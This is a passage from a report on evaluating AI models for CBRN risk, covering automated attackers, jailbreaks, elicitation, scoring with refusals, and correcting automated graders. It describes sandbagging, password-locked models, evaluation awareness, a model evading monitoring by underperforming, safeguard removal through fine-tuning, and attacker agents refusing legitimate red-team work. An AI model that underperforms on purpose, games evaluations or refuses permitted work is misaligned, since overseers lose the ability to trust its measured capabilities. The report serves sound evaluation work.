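These bounds apply only to the attacker that the evaluators used. Success rates varied widely between attackers in a computer security experiment, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), which ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke in fully in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a smaller Qwen model in 25. A service outage cut short 39 of Claude's runs, which may account for all of its failures.

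The choice of attacker matters more as targets improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. If evaluators keep the same attacker for several generations, its success rate may fall because the targets have become more capable than it, even if their safeguards are no better. Evaluators can keep the old attacker for continuity, but should periodically add a stronger one and run it on the older targets too.

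The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the outcome of red-teaming can also depend on the testers' instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. A defensible report of a null result would be narrow, such as "In 20 runs of 15 attempts on these scenarios, this attacker got no answer that met the scoring guide."

### Where automated attackers fall short

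An automated attacker may refuse to do CBRN work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a May 2026 paper from the security firm Dreadnode, describes a toolkit in which an agent chooses and runs attacks from a goal written in ordinary language. Co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refused legitimate work because its underlying model classified the goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training declined to probe sensitive areas such as CBRN, and Dreadnode's CBRN evaluations were still in progress.

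Dalal and colleagues had the same trouble when they tried other models as attacker and judge. Their paper lists the model they used as Claude Haiku 4.5 in one place and Llama 3.3 70B in another. Both were among the three targets, so either way one target was the same model as its attacker and judge.

An attacker's refusal can easily be mistaken for the target resisting an attack. If an attacker declines to write 200 of 300 planned attempts, only 100 reach the target, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 1%. Evaluators need to record attacker refusals separately and check the logs. Erdem classed the interruptions to Claude's runs as refusals in an earlier draft, then corrected this after an audit of the full logs. Developers can use an internal attacker model that doesn't refuse, but outside evaluators often don't have one.

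An attacker that cooperates may still lack the necessary expertise. Dalal and colleagues point out that it may pursue information that sounds dangerous but doesn't affect whether an attempt succeeds, and miss the troubleshooting that does. They suggest that experts map out what a malicious user would need to learn and in what order, and leave only the wording of the conversation to the attacker. This seems a good division of labour, since experts would make the map once and software could reuse it for each new model.

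They also propose using human trials to write the judge's scoring guide. Researchers would record novices working with an expert's help, compare those who succeeded with those who failed, and identify the information that made the difference. This requires enough successes to compare, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial produced very few.

An attacker that learns from a judge's scores also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a classifier gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a polite answer explaining that cats cannot be friends with people. An attacker rewarded for that score could keep asking similar questions without finding any toxic answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such errors inflate the measured success of many attacks. In a CBRN evaluation, a judge that gives high scores to confident technical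 prose could steer the attacker towards eliciting detailed plans that would never work.

More attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 300 attempts on a harmless model will produce about three apparent successes. Evaluators can reduce these errors by using one judge to guide the search and another for the final scores, and by having experts read the apparent successes. Zhang, Lv and colleagues also recommend independent review, because they found that different combinations of attacker and judge uncovered different evidence.

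It is also unclear how automated attackers compare with skilled people. Dreadnode's paper includes no formal comparison with expert operators, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled humans are still better at long chains of reasoning and at problems with little history of attacks. No one appears to have compared the two directly in CBRN since then.

The comparisons in other fields are inconclusive. Dreadnode's paper cites Mulla and colleagues (2025), who analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants at 30 security challenges for language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But the people who automated their attempts may also have been more skilled, and checking whether someone has solved a security challenge is much easier than checking whether a biology protocol would work. In the 2024 paper with the cats, no human participant got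 a reply with a toxicity score above 0.5, but that kind of score was wrong about the cats.

A useful CBRN comparison would give experts and software the same target, goals and time, and have other experts grade the results without knowing which side produced them. The overlap between their findings could also be used to estimate how many kinds of dangerous help both missed. If the experts find 20 kinds and the software finds 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50, assuming the two methods find things independently. Together they have found 38, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easy ones first.

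## Checking that a low score means low capability

A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test failed to bring the ability out. Evaluators try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Those who neglect it will tend to judge models safer than they are, and may not notice the mistake, because a low score alone doesn't show why the model did badly.

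### Causes and signs

The last two causes in the table are easy to confuse. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The transcripts contain declined or evasive answers | Test a version trained without refusals |
| Filters left on | The logs show a block before the model has begun to reason | Switch the filters off |
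| Poor prompting | Small changes to the instructions change the score a lot | Improve the prompts on practice questions |
| Missing tools | The model fails at looking things up or calculating | Supply a browser and suitable software |
| Too few attempts | Results vary widely from one attempt to the next | Repeat the test and allow more computation |
| Adversarial wording | The same wording also lowers scores on harmless questions | Ask plainly, using a version without refusals |
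| Evaluation awareness | The model does better when the task looks like ordinary work | Make the test more realistic |
| Sandbagging | A few correct examples produce a large jump in the score | Train the model further on the task |

Developers can use all these remedies. Outside evaluators of a closed model can usually improve the prompts and tools and allow more attempts, but they need the developer's permission to switch off filters, test a version without refusals or train the model. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power and skill can use all the remedies.

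### Refusals in the denominator

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 of them and gets 43 right.

Accuracy on answered questions = 43 / 60 ≈ 72%

Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong = 43 / 100 = 43%

The lower figure describes what a user would get from this version of the model. It measures capability accurately only if the model would have failed all 40 questions it refused. The higher figure is based on the assumption that those 40 were no harder than the rest. If the model could have answered all of them correctly, its true score would be 83%, so the test shows only that its accuracy on this set is between 43% and 83%.

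The refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous areas of knowledge. Those questions may matter most in a capability evaluation. The best solution is to give the 40 refused questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If it gets 22 of them right, the combined score is 65%.

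Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a successor answers 90 of the same 100 questions and gets 63 right. Its overall score has risen from 43% to 63%, but its accuracy on answered questions has slipped from 72% to 70%, so it may only have become more willing to answer. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's warning that its scores can underestimate a model's abilities because of refusals. Its author suspects that the few large gains in Astra's biology results come from the way OpenAI adjusts for refusals, though he says he lacks the expertise to judge the choice of tests.

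Refusals are common even on harmless biology tasks. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software, and most refusals came from the provider's filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined only 4%, so an evaluator who removed only the model's own refusals would still have faced most of the refusals.

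About 10% of all runs in that study, including those on tasks with hidden hazards, produced no usable output. Evaluators should count technical failures like these separately because they aren't evidence that a model is cautious or incapable.

### What adversarial wording costs

Evaluators who have only the released model sometimes get past its refusals by wording their requests adversarially. The model then answers, but perhaps not as well as it could. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the difference. Because it is hard to grade weapons advice, they made models refuse harmless mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They then got past the refusals in several ways and compared the models' accuracy with their normal accuracy:

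Share of accuracy lost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under adversarial wording) / normal accuracy

The study measured accuracy only on questions the model answered, so refusals could not lower the result. Some jailbreak methods barely reduced accuracy, but the worst reduced it by 92% in mathematics, which would take a model from 94% on school-level problems to about 8%. The methods that got past refusals most often did not reliably preserve accuracy, and larger models did not generally lose less accuracy.

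These losses may be larger than evaluators would see in practice, because the researchers had added most of the refusals themselves. But when they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with only its existing safety training, accuracy still fell by up to 26%, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

The Haiku experiment used matched questions. The researchers reworded arithmetic problems to sound dangerous without changing the arithmetic. Because any strange wording might lower a model's accuracy, they wrote a third version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the questions that the model could solve in that form. Any remaining loss of accuracy probably came from the harmful-sounding subject and the effort to get past the refusal.

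CBRN evaluators can use the same design, for example by pairing a sensitive troubleshooting question with a harmless one that needs the same reasoning. If a model scores 80% on the harmless set and 50% on the sensitive one, it may be holding back, or the sensitive questions may be harder. Experts can check whether they are harder by answering both sets without a model. If the experts do equally well on both, holding back is the more likely explanation. Anyone with access to the model can run this comparison, but the sensitive questions must be written by specialists and stored securely.

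### Training for the worst case

A developer can avoid adversarial wording by training a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic tested such a version of Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, and it fell well short of running one autonomously. The public version refused, so only the helpful-only version's result is evidence of low capability. Nikolić and colleagues urge developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training, so that outsiders can also distinguish refusal from inability.

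Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI went further and trained the model as a well-funded attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, data on the subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

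The public version of the model scored 0.0 on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to comply, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained it on biology and web browsing. It scored higher than the human experts on the same questions, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had improved at biology.

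OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that a non-public version of gpt-oss still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. This is much better evidence of a real limitation than a low score from the public version would have been. The non-public version did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on a set run by SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach it either.

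Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. On the questions gpt-oss had refused, they used adversarial wording and repeated sampling to get answers from the rivals, which may have lowered the rivals' scores further. Both choices make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so they don't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that it added little risk. A bigger weakness is that the worst-case estimate depends on 2025 training methods, and someone may later find a better way to train the published weights.

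Removing dangerous material from the training data may not remove the capability. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Scale AI and its research partners found that knowledge can also persist in specialised biology models after filtering.

A 2026 RAND study found that several open-weight models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and within reach of many capable actors. Few developers test with this in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper recommends, while most met none.

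### More tools, more attempts

Even a model that never refuses can underperform because of the software around it. In a test outside biology, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to make some code run faster. A new scaffold, the software that manages a model's tools and steps, more than doubled the speedup the model achieved, to 427-fold. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance. Evaluators should expect similar gains in some biology tasks, particularly long ones that involve databases and specialised programs.

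Extra attempts are easier to provide than better software, but the results can be misleading. Anthropic reports the best of five attempts on its long virology tasks. That is a fair estimate of what a user could get if they can recognise the good answer, as an expert might, but a novice with five contradictory protocols may be no better off than with one.

Taking the best of several attempts is also a bad way to score multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gets at least one of five attempts right 76% of the time. A majority vote avoids this problem because picking the most common answer doesn't require knowing which one is right. Wallace and colleagues tried voting on two of their biology tests and found no improvement. Evaluators should therefore report the average of single attempts alongside the best result.

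### Looking for deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that hides its ability may do so consistently. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams in which researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detection methods. The red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and their better results with the password proved that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

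A blue team had to identify which of five models were underperforming. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are statistical tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, flagging all three normal models and missing one of the two underperformers. Guessing by coin toss would have been more accurate on average. The red team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes worked better than reading transcripts, but the double negatives caused false alarms.

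In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, and the team identified the one it had missed earlier. But training sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, and only two of the team's five final classifications were correct.

This result is more encouraging for CBRN evaluators than the final score alone, because they mainly need to know how well the model can do and don't have to decide whether it underperformed deliberately. If one example raises the score by 30 points, the higher score is the better estimate of capability, whatever caused the rise.

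But the examples had to come from the same kind of task. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training against refusals. Taylor and colleagues warn that anti-refusal training may even teach a model to give worse answers without saying so, instead of refusing openly. A refusal rate near 0% therefore doesn't prove that a helpful-only version is performing at its full ability. For a sensitive CBRN task, an expert would have to write a correct answer to train on, and that answer could be hazardous.

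The experiment also does not show that one example would always be enough. The passwords made the hidden ability easy to verify, but they may also have made it easier to recover than in a model that had developed its own reasons to underperform. The tests had clear right answers, unlike an open-ended attack plan. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, so they could not estimate how often any method works.

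Some evidence suggests that current models can sandbag when researchers push them to. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that the model sometimes escaped detection by strategically underperforming. This happened in adversarial tests designed to make it evade monitoring, so it is evidence that Astra can sandbag but little evidence of how it behaves in a routine biology evaluation. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

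Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to evaluation awareness. A model that writes "this looks like a test" clearly suspects one, but a model can also notice a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less than Opus 4.5 did. Yet Anthropic concluded from other analysis that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, another LessWrong post. OpenAI names evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results for Astra. Neither company appears to have published a rate of evaluation awareness specifically for CBRN tests. Rates from alignment tests may not carry over, because a question about reconstructing a virus may look more like a test than an ordinary coding request does.

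The rate at which a model recognises CBRN evaluations is more useful alongside a comparison of scores. Evaluators could give the model the same task as an obvious test and as part of an ordinary research project, then see whether it did worse on the obvious test. If it recognised that test 80% of the time but scored equally well on both versions, its awareness would be less worrying, unless it had also recognised the realistic version as a test.

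### The dip in Opus 4.6's results

In Anthropic's trials, experts with doctorates wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than those who had used its predecessor. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model recognised the trial as a test.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
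| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

Differences in the time allowed could also explain the dip. Both measures improve with each extra day, regardless of which model came first, and Anthropic says that the different conditions may account for some of the differences. But the time allowed also varied for the comparison groups, who worked without a model. The uplift ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 imply that these groups scored about 0.27 in two days and 0.31 in four. If they would have scored 0.29 in three days, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 1.8. Extra time seems to have helped people without a model only a little, so it explains the whole dip only if an additional day helps people with a model much more.

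Anthropic's automated tests don't settle whether Opus 4.6's lower scores reflect lower capability. It scored lower than Opus 4.5 on both long virology tasks (0.79 against 0.845 and 0.90 against 0.912), which also involve designing workflows and protocols. It did slightly better on the Virology Capabilities Test and clearly better on creative biology questions (0.603 against 0.524). Holding back on anything sensitive might produce this pattern, but Opus 4.6 was also the first Claude model to pass the lower limit on all six computational tasks in a set involving pathogens. In a separate trial of creative biology, experts did about equally well with either model.

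I think chance and the shorter trial are the likeliest explanations, perhaps combined with a slight weakness at writing protocols. Nothing in these results requires sandbagging, though they cannot exclude it. Anthropic could separate the explanations with a few further tests:

- Run both models in one trial, with random assignment and equal time. If the gap disappears, chance or the time limit probably caused it.
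- Give both models a harmless protocol of similar difficulty. A gap on the harmless task too would point to weaker protocol writing, while a gap only on the virus would suggest hidden refusals or underperformance.
- Present the virus task to both models as a test and as ordinary laboratory work. A larger difference for Opus 4.6 would point to evaluation awareness.
- Train both models on a few correct protocols. A much larger gain for Opus 4.6 would suggest that it had been holding back, although some models improve with training for innocent reasons.

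The size of the possible error also matters. Anthropic's limit for this trial was an average of 1.8 critical failures, below which it would no longer rule a model out. Better elicitation would have had to remove nearly three quarters of the failures by Opus 4.6's users to reach that limit. Anthropic had previously set the limit at 4.5, which would have required removing only about a third, so a moderate shortfall in elicitation could have changed the result.

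## Grading answers automatically and correcting the grader's errors

An evaluation's result depends on how well evaluators draw out a model's ability and how accurately its answers are graded. A test with 200 questions and ten attempts at each produces 2,000 answers, which would take an expert 500 hours to grade at 15 minutes per answer. An automated grader can finish in hours, but its scores are only useful if evaluators know how often it is wrong and in which direction.

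### How a grader applies a scoring guide

Software sends the grading model the question, the scoring guide and the answer, with an instruction to return a score and a reason. The software then adds up the points. Evaluators normally turn off random variation in the grader's output so that the same answer gets the same score each time, but this also means that the grader repeats its mistakes.

A vague grading guide forces the grader to rely on its own knowledge. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 750 life-science tasks, with an average of 25 criteria per task. Each criterion should describe one specific property that a grader can mark as present or absent by reading only the answer. In the earlier test about horse DNA in a beefburger, "points out that nobody tested a sample without meat" would be a good criterion, and "understands contamination" would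 be a poor one.

Even with a good grading guide, CBRN answers are hard to grade because one wrong step can make a long answer worthless. Adding up points hides this. GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for the life sciences, averaged 57.6% of the points on LifeSciBench but reached the 70% pass mark on only 36.1% of tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points while passing less than 20% of the time. Even a 70% pass mark is lenient for a laboratory protocol, since the missing 30% may include the step that all the others depend on.

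Small grading errors matter more under a stricter rule that requires every step to be right. If an answer has 20 steps and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will fail about a third of all perfect answers (1 − 0.98²⁰). If it also misses 30% of fatal errors, it will still pass about 20% of the answers that contain exactly one such error.

A language model, like an untrained person, can miss errors in fluent writing, because the model may have the same misconception that produced them. Language models also tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, according to the review of earlier research in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026).

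Finally, experts disagree, so there may be no single correct grade for an automated grader to match. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues called in another expert when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on an estimated probability. They then averaged all the scores. Averaging can hide disagreement, because if one expert gives an answer 2 and another gives it 8, an automated grader that gives it 5 seems to agree perfectly with the experts, although neither thought it deserved a 5.

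Liu, Ho and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring each task to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts. This makes grading more reliable but excludes contested questions, some of which may matter in a risk assessment. Evaluators who keep such questions should report how often experts agree. If two experts give the same verdict on 85% of answers, an automated grader whose verdicts match either expert's 83% of the time performs almost as well as a human expert.

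### RAND's tests of automated grading

In a June 2025 RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues asked 11 language models to answer knowledge questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques. They chose techniques that someone could use to make harmless stand-ins for biological threats. An automated grader then scored the answers using the researchers' scoring guides.

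GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus got the highest scores, and models with better general reasoning tended to do better. In preliminary checks, the grader performed as well as human experts using the same grading guides. Persaud and colleagues concluded that automated grading of dangerous capabilities may be feasible, but that a more rigorous study was needed to establish the grader's accuracy. They also struggled to write clear guides that accounted for the order of steps. If a guide only lists the necessary steps, an answer can earn full marks even if it puts them in an order that would never work.

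Dev and colleagues, also at RAND, later used 48 expert-graded answers from this work to compare grading methods. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 criteria, and three biologists with doctoral-level training had graded every answer. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the machine's grade and the mean of the three experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale. An error of 12% means the machine was off by an average of 1.2 points on a ten-point question.

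| Grader | Error with the whole guide in one prompt | Error with one criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| Three people with little biology | 18.7% | Not tested |

Checking one criterion at a time seemed to help the smaller models, which may struggle to keep track of many criteria. Most of the differences are small and could be due to chance, but Haiku's improvement is large. More elaborate methods generally did no better than the simple prompt, and some did much worse. On a separate test of answers to harmful requests, having a language model rewrite the scoring guide raised GPT-4.1's error from about 10% to 44%. Automatic tuning of the prompt also often failed, perhaps because the researchers tuned it on synthetic answers that differed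 from the real ones.

The human comparison group was three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory college biology. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, but its lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between individual graders. GPT-4.1 used less than a thousandth of the time and money. The assistants still came fairly close to the experts, probably because the scoring guide supplied much of the expertise they lacked. If so, neither they nor GPT-4.1 would reliably catch an error that the guide's writer hadn't foreseen.

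These results are weaker evidence about grading frontier models' answers. All 48 answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than a frontier model's. The study also doesn't show how far a single expert would have been from the average of the others, which is needed to show that the grader matches an expert.

A useless grader can also have an average error that looks acceptable. In another RAND test, experts scored 70 attempts by AI agents to use a DNA supplier's software. GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt had an error of only 3.8%. With automatically tuned prompts, however, four models all had an error of exactly 18.8%, which suggests that they gave every attempt the same grade. If so, a grader that ignored the attempts would have had an error similar to that of the research assistants in the biology test. Evaluators should therefore check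 what error a constant grade would produce before they trust a low average error.

There is still little public evidence on graders for the strongest models' biology answers. Liu, Ho and colleagues report that independent experts regraded some LifeSciBench answers, but the paper's main text gives no agreement figures.

### A keyword measure that separated nothing

Gupta and colleagues used a much simpler automated method, checking for keywords to judge whether the Amazon model gave practical instruction. They built two word lists from examples of instructional and non-instructional text, one with words such as "steps" and "procedure" and the other with scientific terms such as "gram" and "liter." A conversation counted as instructional if at least one response contained a word from each list. The criterion was met if more than 70% of plans involved such a conversation.

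The keyword measure was 96.0% for biological and radiological plans, 97.0% for nuclear plans and 97.8% for chemical plans. Experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, a difference the keyword measure barely reflected. It would probably also have passed harmless instructions.

Gupta and colleagues searched whole conversations to avoid missing real instruction. But the more responses a conversation contains, the more likely it is to pass by accident. If an ordinary response has a 10% chance of containing both kinds of word, a conversation with 30 responses has a 96% chance of passing (1 − 0.9³⁰).

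In Amazon's study this did little damage, because a domain had to meet several other criteria. But a figure of 97% reported alone could sound like proof of danger. Before using any automated measure, evaluators should run it on a set of answers that experts consider worthless. If most of those answers pass, the measure can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### Correcting the machine's pass rate

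Even a grader that does distinguish good answers from bad ones may pass too many or too few. Evaluators can correct for this by having experts grade a small random sample as well. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small sample that people have labelled with machine predictions for a large one:

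Corrected rate = machine's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert grade − machine grade) in the double-graded sample

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In a capability evaluation, a pass means the answer was correct and usable, so a high pass rate is the worrying result.

Suppose the machine grades 2,000 answers and passes 30% of them. Evaluators then draw another 200 answers at random from the same test, and the machine and the experts grade them separately.

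| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Machine fails | 4 | 132 | 136 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The machine passed 20 more answers than the experts did, or 10% of the sample:

Corrected rate = 30% + (44 − 64)/200 = 20%

The uncertainty has two sources, the limited number of machine grades and the limited number of double-graded answers. The grades differed on 28 of the 200 answers, so the variance of the difference is 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is then

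SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/2,000 + 0.13/200) ≈ 0.027

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%. Without the correction, evaluators would have reported 30%, with a narrower interval of 28% to 32% that excludes the corrected estimate.

Experts passed 22% of the answers in the sample. To get the same standard error without machine grades, evaluators would have needed about 0.22 × 0.78/0.0275² ≈ 227 expert grades. The 2,000 machine grades therefore saved only about 27 expert grades.

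Suppose a better grader makes 8 false passes and 4 false fails in the same sample, and passes 24% of the 2,000 answers. The corrected rate is 22%, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. Reaching that standard error with expert grades alone would take about 440 of them instead of 200, so the grader saves more than half of the expert work.

Even with unlimited machine grades, the poor grader's 200 double-graded answers would give an estimate only about as precise as 264 expert grades would, because most of the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the machine and the experts. If the machine made 36 false passes instead of 24, this correction would give a less precise estimate than the 200 expert grades alone.

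A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine's grades less weight when they are less informative:

Estimate = expert rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate on the 2,000 answers − machine rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the machine's grades. For the poor grader, the best weight is about 0.54. The estimate becomes 21%, and the 200 expert grades are as informative as about 340 would be without the machine. For the better grader, the best weight is about 0.73, and the same 200 grades are as informative as about 540. With the original correction, a poor grader saves almost no expert time. Weighting lets it save some, but improving the grader saves far more.

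*The RAT* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result from tests of a question-answering system. Adding 5,000 machine grades to 200 human ones narrowed the confidence interval only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, about as much as 75 more human grades would have. The automated grader recognised most good answers but also passed many bad ones. Evaluators can check for this problem cheaply by having both experts and the automated grader grade a pilot sample before deciding how many expert grades to collect.

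### When the correction fails

The double-graded answers have to be a random sample of the answers that the evaluators want to describe. If experts saw only the answers that the machine passed, because those look dangerous, they would find the 24 false passes in the example but miss the 4 false fails. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,400 answers that the machine failed would actually be correct and usable, and those are the most important ones for a safety evaluation to catch. Experts can still check a larger share of the passes, as long as evaluators choose randomly within each group and weight the results to match the full set.

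Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't affect which answers evaluators collect next. An automated attacker that learns from its scores breaks this assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* discusses extensions for some kinds of adaptive sampling, but using a fixed set of scenarios is simpler. Evaluators should treat ten answers to the same scenario as related, or the standard error will be too small.

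A corrected average doesn't show which individual grades are wrong. If a model produces one complete and accurate dangerous protocol among 2,000 answers, the average will barely change, and experts still need to find that answer. A few human grades can make individual scores somewhat more reliable. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a specialised method and an ordinary logistic regression, each using a small number of human labels, both predicted human ratings better than the raw machine scores did. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes keeping only the machine grades that are likely to match human ones. In that study, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons between chatbot answers, but those comparisons were partly a matter of taste, and the figure may be quite different for technical biology.

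Using several automated graders doesn't remove the need for experts either. Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that language-model judges mostly agreed on whether a test had failed but agreed less on the severity and the reasons. Models that wrote effective attacks were not necessarily reliable judges. Agreement between judges is only weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

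### Why agreement has to be measured again

Agreement between a grader and experts can change even if nobody changes the grader, because each new model produces different answers. This is called grader drift. In the example, the poor grader passed 15% of the answers that experts failed and 91% of those that experts passed. Suppose the next model is no more capable, so its true pass rate is still 20%, but it writes more convincingly. If the grader now passes 30% of the answers that experts would fail, the pass rate it reports rises to 42%. Evaluators who subtract the old correction of 10 points will report 32% and raise a false alarm.

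Drift in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose the next model's true rate doubles to 40%, but the grader passes only 60% of the correct answers because many involve material missing from its training. If it still passes 15% of the incorrect answers, its overall pass rate is 33%. With the old correction, evaluators would report 23%, and the doubling would look like a small and possibly random increase.

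Expert graders eventually face the same problem, since the strongest models already outscore specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An expert may mark an unfamiliar but correct method as wrong, and an automated grader following that expert's guide will do the same. Because their grades agree, the correction will miss the error. Experts therefore need time to check unusual answers against the literature. Grading depends less on the grader's knowledge when a program or laboratory can check the results, as with the tasks in ABC-Bench.

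An attacker trained against the grader can cause drift faster than a new model does, because it learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Agreement measured before this training will then overstate the grader's reliability, so evaluators should take the double-graded sample from answers that the trained attacker elicits.

Changes to the grader or its instructions can be just as damaging. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a study in which GPT-4o graded schoolchildren's writing about scientific evidence. Agreement with human graders was measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75 at first but fell to −0.05 when the researchers removed context from the prompts and stopped human oversight. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which did more harm. CBRN grading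 is a different task, but evaluators could also shorten a prompt or stop checking grades once the system seemed to work.

Evaluators can detect changes to the grader by keeping a set of expert-graded answers and rerunning the grader on them before each evaluation. To detect drift caused by a new model, they need experts to grade some of that model's answers. In the false-alarm example, the correction needed to change from 10 points to about 22. Evaluators could easily miss a shift of that size with a new sample of 50 answers, but would probably detect it with 200.

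## Estimating human uplift from automated scores

Accurate grades show what a model can write, but the thresholds concern what people can do with its help. If automated scores could predict the result of a human trial, evaluators could estimate a new model's uplift within days. Researchers have proposed two ways to do this, but little public data exists to test either.

### Two proposals

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (Barrett et al., 2024) proposes first running many models through both cheap open tests and costly closed evaluations by experts, then measuring the correlation between the two sets of results. If the correlation is strong, researchers can use the open tests to choose which new models the experts should examine.

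An expert evaluation is much quicker than an uplift trial, so this approach could produce dozens of data points. But it predicts what experts think of a model, and someone would still have to link their verdicts to what users achieve. The correlation may also be weakest where evaluators need it most. Suppose it is 0.9 across a wide range of models, from small ones to the frontier. Much of that comes from the obvious gap between weak and strong models. If u is the spread of test scores among the leading models divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among the leaders is

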